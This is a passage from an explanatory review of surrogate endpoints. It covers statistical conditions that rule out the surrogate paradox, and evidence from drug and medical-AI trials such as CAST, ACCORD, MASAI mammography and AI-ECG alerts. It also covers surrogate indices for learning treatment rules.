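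### Three conditions that exclude the paradox

A developer may be content to know only that a treatment which improves the surrogate does not make the outcome worse. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, credit Wang and Taylor with three conditions that together guarantee this on average. Let μ₁(s) be the average outcome of treated patients whose surrogate has the value s, and μ₀(s) the same for untreated patients, with higher values better for both surrogate and outcome. The conditions can be stated as follows:

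1. The outcome rises with the surrogate: μ₀(s) never falls as s increases.
2. Treatment improves the surrogate's whole distribution: for every value s, at least as many treated patients as untreated patients are above it.
3. There is no residual harm: μ₁(s) is at least as high as μ₀(s) for every s.

These conditions are enough because neither step from the untreated to the treated average can lower the outcome. The first step gives the untreated patients the treated patients' surrogate values but keeps the untreated relationship μ₀. By conditions 1 and 2, this cannot lower their average outcome. The second step replaces μ₀ with μ₁, which gives the treated patients' average outcome. By condition 3, this cannot lower the average either.

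The drug in the table satisfies condition 1 because survival in untreated patients is higher with suppression (98%) than without it (95%). The same is true in treated patients (95% versus 85%). The drug satisfies condition 2 because suppression either occurs or doesn't, and it occurs more often on the drug. It fails condition 3 because survival is lower on the drug than without it, both among patients with suppression (95% versus 98%) and among those without (85% versus 95%).

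The example from Yin and colleagues also breaks condition 3, even though the drug acts only through heart rhythm. Among patients without suppression, about 97% survive untreated and about 10% survive on the drug, because the drug changes who is in that group. Nearly all unsuppressed patients are people who would survive anyway if no one takes the drug, but nine in ten are vulnerable if everyone does. "Residual harm" in condition 3 therefore includes differences between the patients as well as direct toxicity.

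A better average isn't enough to meet condition 2. A vasopressor policy might raise average blood pressure from 65 to 68 mmHg by pushing some patients to 90 while others fall to 50. Condition 1 is also a problem for blood pressure, since very high values are dangerous. A reward can avoid this problem by scoring how close blood pressure is to a healthy range, but that score must then meet all three conditions.

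The conditions are stricter than necessary. The safer drug described above, which prevents 1.2 deaths and causes 1.0, breaks condition 3 but still helps on balance. However, a guarantee about the average still allows harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives a constructed example that satisfies Prentice's main condition and in which treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate. Treatment helps 26.5% of patients and harms 23.5%, so good outcomes become 3 percentage points more common. A policy meant to choose the right treatment for each patient would have to distinguish these two groups, and the surrogate does not identify them.

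### Predicting the next trial

Researchers have developed statistical tests of the three conditions. Hsiao and colleagues point out that these tests work only in a completed trial that measured the outcome, where the real effect is already known. In a new trial that measures only the surrogate, the conditions protect patients only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome has stayed the same, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely.

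One method assumes that the relationship between surrogate and outcome has shifted by a limited amount. It simulates many versions of μ₁ and μ₀ around the curves from the old trial, applies each pair to the surrogate values in the new trial, and calculates the treatment effect on the outcome. The share of negative effects, called the *resilience probability*, estimates the probability of a surrogate paradox, so a low value is reassuring despite the name.

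In the HIV application, the old trial compared three-drug with two-drug treatment in 830 patients. The surrogate was the change over 24 weeks in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood. The new trial also compared three drugs with two, in 352 patients, but measured only CD4 cells. The resilience probability was 1.4%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

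This result depends on how far the authors allowed the curves to shift, which they had to choose themselves because they had only one old trial. Based on their published figures, doubling the spread of the simulated effects would raise the probability to about 14%. They report that the risk is low under modest shifts and higher under large ones. The calculation is most useful for estimating how different the new trial would have to be before a paradox became likely.

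Hsiao and Parast address this weakness by using several old trials to estimate how much the curves usually shift, which researchers would otherwise have to guess. Earlier methods for several trials assumed that effects follow a normal distribution and that the surrogate and outcome have a linear relationship, while theirs allows curves of many shapes. It still assumes that all the trials, including the new one, are drawn from the same family. If five trials tested drugs of one class and the new trial tests a drug with a different mechanism, the variation among the five may be of little use for predicting how the curves will shift in the new one.

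### Moving a surrogate to new patients

A surrogate can also be valid in some patients but not in others. Knowlton, Tian and Parast note in *A General Framework to Assess Complex Heterogeneity* that most methods for evaluating a surrogate ignore this possibility. If a surrogate works in young patients but not in old ones, a trial with mostly young patients will make it look valid, which will mislead a hospital with mostly old patients.

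Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address this problem when researchers have a complete trial in one population and only baseline characteristics, such as age and kidney function, from another. They transform the surrogate so that the treatment's effect on it is as close as possible to its effect on the outcome in each patient. The score for a transformation is

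E[Δ_Y²] − E[(Δ_Y − Δ_g)²]

where Δ_Y is a patient's treatment effect on the outcome and Δ_g the effect on the transformed surrogate. A score of zero means that the surrogate is no better than ignoring it, and a negative score means that it is misleading.

Nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment, so many combinations of individual effects fit the same trial. Liu and colleagues calculate the score under the worst combination they consider plausible, and choose the transformation whose worst score is highest. When the data are compatible with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the method shrinks the transformation towards zero. Because the method is cautious, it may give a useful surrogate a low score.

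The method adjusts the trial data to match the baseline characteristics of the new population. It assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would have the same surrogate and outcome values under each treatment in both places. That assumption can fail when the available care differs. For example, matching the children in the FEAST trial by age and illness to those in a better-equipped hospital would not correct for any difference that ventilators make.

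Liu and colleagues illustrated the method with trials in chronic kidney disease, using the change in kidney filtration at 18 months as a surrogate for the change at two years. This is an easier case than most because the surrogate and the outcome are the same measurement taken six months apart. It does not show how well the method would work when the surrogate is a laboratory value and the outcome is death.

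### What a policy needs from a surrogate

Prentice noted in 1989 that whether a measurement is a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking history could stand in for lung cancer when they compare educational programmes, but it would be useless for comparing preventive drugs. Condition 3 explains why, since each treatment has its own effects apart from the surrogate. The relationship between surrogate and outcome, μ₀, can also differ between populations. Evidence that a surrogate is valid therefore applies to a particular class of treatment in a particular population.

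A clinical trial usually compares a few treatments chosen in advance, so researchers can ask whether the surrogate is valid for that comparison. A policy chooses among all its available actions, so the surrogate must be valid for many more comparisons. The AI Clinician's 25 actions make 300 pairs in each patient state. If developers rewarded such a system for better blood pressure or lactate, they would need to know, for each important pair, that the action with the better measurement was not more harmful in other ways. Trials that compare a standard dose of one drug with placebo provide very little of this evidence.

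A policy also selects the treatments with the largest effect on the surrogate, and these may have the worst other effects. Suppose a low dose of the arrhythmia drug raises suppression to 60% and has no other effect. Mortality is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%, compared with 3.8% without treatment. A policy rewarded for suppression would instead choose the high dose in the table, which has 80% suppression and 7.0% mortality. So would a policy rewarded for survival as predicted from suppression and the untreated death rates, because the high dose's predicted mortality is 2.6%. A trial of the low dose alone could have correctly shown that suppression was an excellent surrogate at that dose.

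Separate trials of two drugs may show that each is safe at a given surrogate value, but not what happens when a patient receives both. A policy can also change which patients get a familiar drug. The AI Clinician, for example, would have given vasopressors more often than the clinicians did. The additional doses would go to patients whose doctors had decided against the drug, and blood pressure may not be linked to survival in these patients as it was in those who received vasopressors.

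Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the policy to doses, combinations and patients similar to those in trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. This also gives the policy less room to find treatments better than those already in use. If the policy recommends a dose outside the tested range, the surrogate can support a trial of that dose, but the trial would have to measure patients' outcomes to show that the dose helps.

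## Have surrogates predicted patient benefit in trials of drugs and AI?

Surrogates have a mixed record. Drugs that lower the amount of HIV in the blood also keep patients alive, but two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack more than doubled the death rate. Doctors know this because large randomised trials measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Few trials of medical AI have measured both. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Topol counted 88 randomised trials of medical AI published by spring 2024. Most measured intermediate results, such as the detection of a colon polyp, and none had mortality as its primary end point.

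### Arrhythmia drugs after a heart attack

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to suppress the beats with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and checked the effect with portable heart monitors. They then randomised only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to the active drug or a placebo.

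This design favoured the surrogate, since every patient in the main comparison had already shown the desired improvement. Yet after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). This is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial.

The drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia, which they were supposed to prevent. By a later count, 43 patients on the two drugs had died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. Deaths from other heart problems were also more common (17 compared with 5), but non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks occurred about equally often in both groups. A developer who rewarded suppression and subtracted points for these non-fatal problems would still have favoured the drugs.

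The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer treat such patients solely to suppress these arrhythmias. This goes somewhat further than the results for two drugs support. A safer drug might still help by suppressing the same beats, but after CAST nobody could simply assume that it would.

### Lowering blood sugar

Among people with type 2 diabetes, those with higher blood sugar have more heart disease. The ACCORD trial, published in 2008, tested whether lowering blood sugar further would help. It randomised 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to an intensive or a standard target for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. Intensive treatment improved the surrogate, with median HbA1c settling at 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. But 257 patients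 in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group, a relative increase of 22% (95% interval 1% to 46%). The investigators ended intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years.

Patients in ACCORD's intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, and a companion study found that their diabetic eye disease progressed more slowly. HbA1c was therefore a reasonable guide to some outcomes but a bad guide to survival in the same patients. The cause of the extra deaths remains unclear, partly because the intensive group had lower blood sugar and also took more drugs in more combinations.

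The NICE-SUGAR trial (2009) randomised 6,104 adults in intensive care to tight glucose control (a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL) or conventional control (180 mg/dL or less). By 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the conventional group. Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% and 0.5% respectively. A reward based on average glucose could easily fail to reflect these episodes, because a few very low values barely change the mean and may even bring it closer to the target.

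An earlier trial in a single Belgian hospital had found the opposite. Among 1,548 mostly surgical patients, tight glucose control reduced deaths in intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%. The two trials differed in their patients, how those patients were fed, and how high blood sugar was allowed to rise in the comparison group. A developer who trained a glucose policy on the evidence available in 2001 could have cited a randomised trial to support the surrogate, and the policy could still have harmed patients elsewhere.

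### Why HIV viral load has done better

Viral load is the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. In 1997, the ACTG 320 trial compared a three-drug combination with a two-drug one in 1,156 patients with advanced infection. In the three-drug group, 6% of patients developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% in the two-drug group. The death rates alone were 1.4% and 3.1%. Changes in viral load paralleled these clinical results.

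The mechanism explains much of this success. HIV causes AIDS by destroying immune cells, and the drugs work by stopping the virus from copying itself. Viral load therefore measures the cause of the disease, and most of the drugs' benefit comes from lowering it. Extra heartbeats, by contrast, may be only a sign of damaged heart muscle. Suppressing them would then leave the damage untouched, while the drug affects the heart in other ways. High blood sugar causes some of the harm in diabetes, but insulin can push it too low, and the risk of death also depends on many other factors.

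Whether a surrogate predicts patient benefit depends on the treatment as well as the disease. HIV drugs raise the number of CD4 immune cells, and patients with higher counts do better. In two trials, ESPRIT and SILCAAT, researchers tried to raise the count more directly by adding interleukin-2, which stimulates immune cells, to the HIV treatment of some of the 5,806 patients. CD4 counts rose, but serious infections and deaths did not clearly decrease. A plausible explanation is that the additional cells gave little extra protection. Even viral load has limits as a surrogate, because two drug combinations can suppress the virus equally well but differ in how much they damage the kidneys or bones.

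### Mammography: from cancers found to cancers missed

Breast screening has produced some of the best randomised evidence on an AI surrogate. In the Swedish MASAI trial, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, as is standard. The AI was used to assign each examination to one or two radiologists and to help them detect suspicious findings.

The earliest results concerned cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44% less reading work for radiologists when AI was used.

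Finding more cancers helps only if earlier treatment improves outcomes for the women who have them. *Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She then has treatment that cannot benefit her, but her case still counts as a success when the detection rate is the measure.

The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call AI "non-inferior" if they could exclude an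 increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% meets that standard. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so overdiagnosis can increase it. The table shows this with the trial's rates per 1,000 women and one invented case.

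| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reading | 5.0 | 1.76 | 74% |
| Reading with AI | 6.4 | 1.55 | 81% |
| Invented case: all extra cancers overdiagnosed | 6.4 | 1.76 | 78% |

In the invented case, AI helps nobody, but sensitivity still rises by four percentage points. More than half of the apparent improvement could therefore occur without any benefit.

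The real figures don't show how much overdiagnosis there was. AI reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women and was followed by 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so the drop in interval cancers accounts for about one in seven of the extra cases. The rest must be cancers that would have been found later or would never have caused harm. Following both groups through later screening rounds would help separate these explanations, because the standard group's total should catch up if AI mostly found cancers early.

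The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. However, a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused trouble could also fit that description. Better evidence against heavy overdiagnosis is that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet invaded surrounding tissue and often never do. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer that were large or had spread locally (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive.

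It remains an assumption that fewer interval cancers will mean fewer deaths. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez describes a potential decrease in mortality but notes that the trial did not evaluate long-term outcomes. Older trials found fewer breast cancer deaths with mammography than without screening. But the additional cancers found with AI are ones two radiologists would have missed, and early treatment may help more or less with these than with the average cancer.

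By the earlier sample-size formula, a mortality trial would need about 744,000 women per arm to detect a difference between 2.0 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women during follow-up with standard reading and 1.8 with AI. The existing result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. That may be enough for a health service that mainly wants to save radiologists' time, but it is much weaker evidence that AI saves lives.

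### Colonoscopy: more polyps, but fewer cancers?

In computer-aided colonoscopy, software marks possible polyps on the live video. The surrogate is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas can prevent colorectal cancer, so there is a clear mechanism by which a higher detection rate could benefit patients.

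In a 2023 meta-analysis of 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients, Hassan and colleagues found detection rates of 44.0% with the software and 35.9% without it. The software did not clearly increase the detection of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and more likely to become cancer. With the software, doctors removed more growths that could not become cancer, an average of 0.52 per examination instead of 0.34.

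Evidence that higher detection prevents cancer comes mostly from comparisons between doctors. In a 2014 study of about 315,000 colonoscopies, Corley and colleagues found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after the examination. If each point gained with the software also lowered that risk by 3%, a gain of 8.1 points would lower it by about 22% (0.97^8.1 ≈ 0.78).

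That estimate is probably too optimistic. A doctor with a high detection rate may also clean the bowel wall more thoroughly, withdraw the instrument more slowly and remove growths more completely, and each of these could prevent cancer. Software that draws a box around a small polyp changes only part of what such a doctor does. It may also raise the detection rate mainly by finding small adenomas, most of which would never have become cancer.

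The trials that Hassan and colleagues pooled compared what doctors found in one examination, or in two performed close together, so they could not show how many patients developed cancer years later. Their results support the claim that the software finds more adenomas, but any estimate of how many cancers it prevents is an extrapolation. Overdiagnosis is a concern here too. Removing a harmless polyp is a much smaller procedure than breast surgery, but it carries a small risk of bleeding and may lead to years of additional colonoscopies.

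A large and long enough trial could measure cancer directly. If 1.0% of patients developed colorectal cancer over ten years after ordinary colonoscopy and 0.9% after computer-aided colonoscopy, the trial would need about 148,000 patients per arm by the same formula.

### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Patients whose blood pressure falls during surgery are more likely to suffer kidney injury or heart damage afterwards, and more likely to die. The Hypotension Prediction Index, sold by Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the pressure wave in an artery and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the chance that mean pressure will soon drop below 65 mmHg. A high score prompts the anaesthetist to give fluid or drugs before the pressure drops.

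The hypotension prediction index seems to reduce the time patients spend with low blood pressure. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (Felippe, Pinho and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomised trials with 789 patients and found an average reduction of 16 minutes. The risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.81, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.36, so the effect could be anything from roughly halving the risk to raising it by about a third.

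The largest trial, HYT, was designed to measure patient outcomes. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised 917 patients at 28 hospitals. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients whose treatment was guided by the index and 7.0% of those who received standard care. Complications of any kind occurred in 31.9% of the index group and 29.7% of the standard-care group. Five patients died in the index group and four in the standard-care group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

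It is unclear whether HYT is another case in which the surrogate improved but patients did not, because the trial did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. The index may have reduced hypotension without protecting the kidneys, or it may not have reduced hypotension much in these hospitals, where ordinary care may already have been good.

Pooling the trials does not solve this problem. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) combined eight trials with 1,534 patients and found about 20 fewer minutes of low blood pressure, but no clear effect on kidney injury, complications or death. The blood pressure results came from 617 patients in seven trials, while the outcome results came from 1,310 patients in four trials,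 917 of them in HYT. Most of the patients with kidney data therefore provide no evidence on whether the surrogate improved. The meta-analysis also rates the blood pressure results as being at high risk of bias because the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index.

*Year in Review 2025* describes a small trial by Habicher and colleagues that measured both hypotension and kidney injury in 150 patients having lung surgery. Treatment guided by the index reduced the number and total duration of hypotensive episodes. Kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it, and markers of kidney stress did not differ either. Eight cases of kidney injury are far too few to show whether reducing hypotension helped.

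Even if low pressure directly causes complications, trials of this size could miss the benefit. Felippe and colleagues cite observational work in which a fall to 65 mmHg or below was associated with 17% higher odds of a major complication. If that association were entirely causal, and the index prevented a fall that every patient would otherwise have, a complication rate of about 30%, as in HYT, would drop to roughly 27%. Detecting that change would require about 3,100 patients per arm. HYT had about 460 per arm, and the index shortens episodes of low pressure but does not eliminate them.

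There are also good reasons to doubt that the association is fully causal. In *Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on HYT, da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026) argue that patients whose pressure falls may simply have weaker hearts, more inflammation or more difficult operations. Blood flow through the kidney also depends on the pressure in its veins, which can rise during abdominal surgery. Vasopressors can raise arterial pressure while changing blood flow within the kidney, and patients in HYT received more of them when anaesthetists used the index. Some of those doses may have been unnecessary, because the index can predict a fall in pressure that would never have happened.

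A trial of blood pressure targets gives the surrogate more support. In HISTAP (2026), as summarised by Critical Care Reviews, Italian researchers randomised 636 older patients with chronic high blood pressure to a minimum mean pressure of 80 or 65 mmHg during major abdominal surgery. They analysed the 630 who had the operation. Average pressures were 88 and 77 mmHg. Kidney injury occurred in 23.5% of the higher-pressure group and 33.7% of the lower-pressure group. The reduction was in mild and moderate cases, while severe kidney injury affected 1.3% of each group. Eight patients died in the higher-pressure group and six in the lower-pressure group, too few for a useful comparison.

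HISTAP suggests that pressure during surgery matters for some patients, but it did not test the index, and both average pressures among its patients were well above 65 mmHg. In someone whose body has adapted to high blood pressure, time below 65 may be the wrong measure. Mild kidney injury is also partly a surrogate, since doctors diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, or a fall in urine output, and patients may recover fully.

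### An AI alert that measured deaths

The trial that prompted Topol's article measured survival directly. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied 15,965 patients of 39 physicians at two hospitals in Taiwan. An AI system used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. In the intervention group, physicians received a report and a warning if the patient's risk score was above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About one in ten of the hospitals' patients scored that high.

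Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). Among patients with high-risk recordings, the ratio was 0.69, and those in the intervention group received more intensive care. This pattern is consistent with the warnings leading physicians to treat dangerous conditions sooner, but Lin and colleagues say they have not fully established how the alert reduced deaths.

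The size of the benefit is uncertain. The upper end of the interval is close to no effect, and by the earlier formula, a trial would need about 12,000 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4.3% to 3.6%, but this one had about 8,000. Trials that detect an effect with too few patients tend to overestimate it. Among high-risk patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which is hard to trust because it reflects only about 20 deaths. Many of the authors could benefit financially from use of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals. A second trial in other hospitals would be valuable.

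Even so, the trial showed whether the whole intervention affected survival, which the screening and hypotension trials left open. It compared survival with and without the intervention, so it did not need evidence that a higher risk score causes death or that more intensive care prevents it. The trial was feasible because about 4% of patients died within three months, the hospitals already recorded electrocardiograms, and sending physicians automatic warnings costs little even for thousands of patients.

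Those conditions are less common in planned surgery. In HYT's standard-care group, 0.9% of patients died within 30 days. A trial of the hypotension index would need about 60,000 patients per arm to detect the same relative reduction in deaths as in the electrocardiogram trial.

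## Can early measurements replace a long-term outcome when learning whom to treat?

When a trial would take too long or need too many patients to compare survival directly, researchers can try to predict survival from several early measurements. Economists have the same problem with long-term earnings and employment. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome, and the assumptions this requires. Other researchers have since used such predictions to choose whom to treat, which is harder than estimating an average effect.

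### How the surrogate index works

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with standard treatment for a serious infection. The researchers want to know whether the drug improves survival at one year, but they have followed the patients for only six weeks. They also have older records of similar patients, which include the same six-week measurements and survival at one year. These records need not show which treatment anyone received.

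The method has three steps:

1. Using the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome Y from the early measurements S and baseline features X, such as age. This prediction is the *surrogate index*, m(s, x) = E_old[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of every patient in the new trial.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the untreated group from the average prediction in the treated group.

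In the simplest case, the index is a weighted sum of early measurements. Suppose the drug clears the infection in 30 more of every 100 patients, and in the older records, survival was 10 percentage points higher among patients whose infections cleared. The predicted effect on survival is then 0.30 × 10 = 3 percentage points. Other early measurements would add terms, with weights that come from the data rather than the researchers' judgement.

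The result is correct on average under three assumptions. Below, Z is the treatment, Y(1) and Y(0) are a patient's outcomes with and without it, S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early measurements, and ⟂ means "is independent of".

- *Unconfoundedness*: in the new trial, patients with the same baseline features do not differ systematically between the treatment groups. Randomisation ensures this. In symbols, Z ⟂ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X.
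- *Surrogacy*: among trial patients with the same early measurements and baseline features, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. In symbols, Z ⟂ Y | S, X. This is Prentice's main condition, applied to a whole set of measurements.
- *Comparability*: patients with the same early measurements and baseline features have the same chances of each outcome in the trial and in the older records. In symbols, P_new(Y | S, X) = P_old(Y | S, X).

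Researchers cannot check surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

More measurements make surrogacy more plausible. If the drug affects survival through the infection, the kidneys and the heart, an index that includes only the infection misses two of the three routes. But extra measurements do not remove hidden common causes. Frail patients may clear infections slowly and die more often for other reasons. If the records do not show frailty, the model will attribute some of those deaths to the infection and overestimate the benefit of clearing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this can happen even when the early measurements capture every route from treatment to outcome, and can lead to a surrogate paradox. *The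 Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) modifies the method to address the same weakness.

### Tests against known long-term results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomised trial of 5,445 people in Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They tried to predict this effect using only the first six quarters of Riverside data and a model fitted to 13,725 people at three other sites. The average effect over those six quarters was 11.7 points, well above the nine-year average because the effect later faded. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, with a standard error half that of the estimate from the full nine years.

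The result is impressive, but not all of the assumptions held. With the long-term data restored, people in Riverside had employment rates about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early records, a small but statistically clear violation of comparability. Without assuming comparability, the data were compatible with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points. The task was also easier than most medical ones, where an early measurement such as a lactate level is not part of the outcome, such as one-year survival. Here the outcome was average employment over 36 quarters, and the index included six of those quarters.

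Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise with nine randomised trials in development economics, including deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. Every version of the index underestimated the long-term effect on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The average true effect was 0.105, so the average estimate was about half of that or less. The researchers fitted the models to each trial's own control group, which should have helped with comparability. They suspect that the early measurements missed some of the ways the treatments worked.

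Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This would be unsafe for drugs, because the effects that the index did not capture in their trials seem to have been mostly beneficial, while those of a drug may be toxic. An index based only on arrhythmia suppression would have overestimated the benefit of encainide and flecainide.

### From an average effect to a treatment rule

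A policy has to choose before the six-week measurements exist, so it can use only baseline features. The early measurements help to train it. For a patient with features x, the rule is to treat if

E_new[m(S, X) | Z = 1, X = x] > E_new[m(S, X) | Z = 0, X = x]

Under this rule, a patient gets the treatment if similar patients in the trial had a higher average index with it than without it. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, prove that under the three assumptions above, the best rule for the index is also the best rule for the real outcome. They also show that a weaker condition, *sign preservation*, is enough. The index may be wrong about the size of an effect as long as it has the right direction for every kind of patient.

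An index with the correct average effect can easily fail this condition. Suppose half of the patients are under 65:

| | True effect on survival | Effect predicted by the index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | +3 points | −2 points | Do not treat |
| 65 and over | −2 points | +3 points | Treat |
| Average | +0.5 points | +0.5 points | |

The two errors cancel, so the estimate of the average effect is still correct. But the rule treats only the patients whom treatment harms, which lowers overall survival by 1 point. Treating everyone would raise it by 0.5 points, and treating only the younger patients would raise it by 1.5. Yang and colleagues measure the loss, or *regret*, by adding up the size of the true effect over all patients the rule gets wrong. Here it is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 points, the difference in survival between the best rule and this one.

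Chance is also a bigger problem for a treatment rule than for an average effect. If researchers divide a trial into ten equal subgroups, the standard error in each is about three times as large as for the whole trial. Even when the average effect is clear, the estimates in several subgroups may then have the wrong sign by chance.

An index that gets the sign of a treatment's effect right is enough only if the outcome includes everything that matters to the decision. Suppose a drug raises survival by 2 points, and patients would accept its side effects for any gain above 1.5. An index that captures half of the benefit, as in the development trials, would predict a gain of 1 point. A rule that weighed this predicted gain against the side effects would wrongly withhold the drug, even though the index had the right sign.

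### When the best predictor is the wrong guide

Developers often judge a model by how well it predicts the outcome. For choosing treatments, however, a measurement is useful only if it reflects what the treatment changes. Suppose the researchers in the infection trial have two six-week measurements, each positive in half of the older records and unrelated to the other:

| | Walks unaided | Infection cleared |
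|---|---|---|
| One-year survival if yes | 95% | 85% |
| One-year survival if no | 65% | 75% |
| Share of variation in survival explained | 14% | 1.6% |
| Change with the drug, under 65 | none | 40% to 70% |
| Change with the drug, 65 and over | none | 60% to 40% |
| Predicted effect on survival, under 65 | none | +3 points |
| Predicted effect on survival, 65 and over | none | −2 points |

Suppose also that the drug affects survival only through the infection, and that clearing the infection raises survival by 10 points. The last column then gives the right decision for both age groups. Walking explains about nine times as much of the variation in survival as the infection does, but an index that used walking alone would predict no effect for anyone.

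In practice, such an index would mislead. With 200 patients per arm in each age group, chance would typically make the share who can walk differ between the arms by a few percentage points. The standard error of the difference is 5 points, which the index would convert into 1.5 points of survival. The rule would then treat one age group and not the other more or less at random.

Using both infection and walking gives the right answer on average, but walking adds noise. The standard error for each age group would be about 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 for infection alone. But researchers rarely know in advance that a drug has no effect on walking, and if it does have one, leaving walking out would violate the surrogacy assumption.

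Yang and colleagues warn that highly predictive measurements may not lead to good policies, because predicting an outcome is different from predicting how a treatment changes it. Consistent with this, Bernard and colleagues found no link between the accuracy of a model's predictions and the bias in its estimated treatment effects. They also tried a version of the index that selects measurements if they predict either the outcome or the treatment, but it was only about as accurate as the standard versions.

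### A test on newspaper subscribers

Yang and colleagues tested their method on digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe*, not on patients. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, 806 paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The researchers chose them at random, but gave subscribers who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance of getting the discount. The index used what subscribers paid and read in the first six months to predict future revenue.

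Eighteen months after the experiment began, Yang and colleagues trained a second policy on actual revenue and compared it with the index-trained policy. The index-trained policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. It did better than offering no discounts when the index used more than the first month of data, but a policy trained directly on early revenue did not detectably do so. This supports the index over a simple short-term target in this setting.

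It is much less clear that the index was as good as the real outcome. The test had low power, as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop of specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Eckles is an author of both papers.

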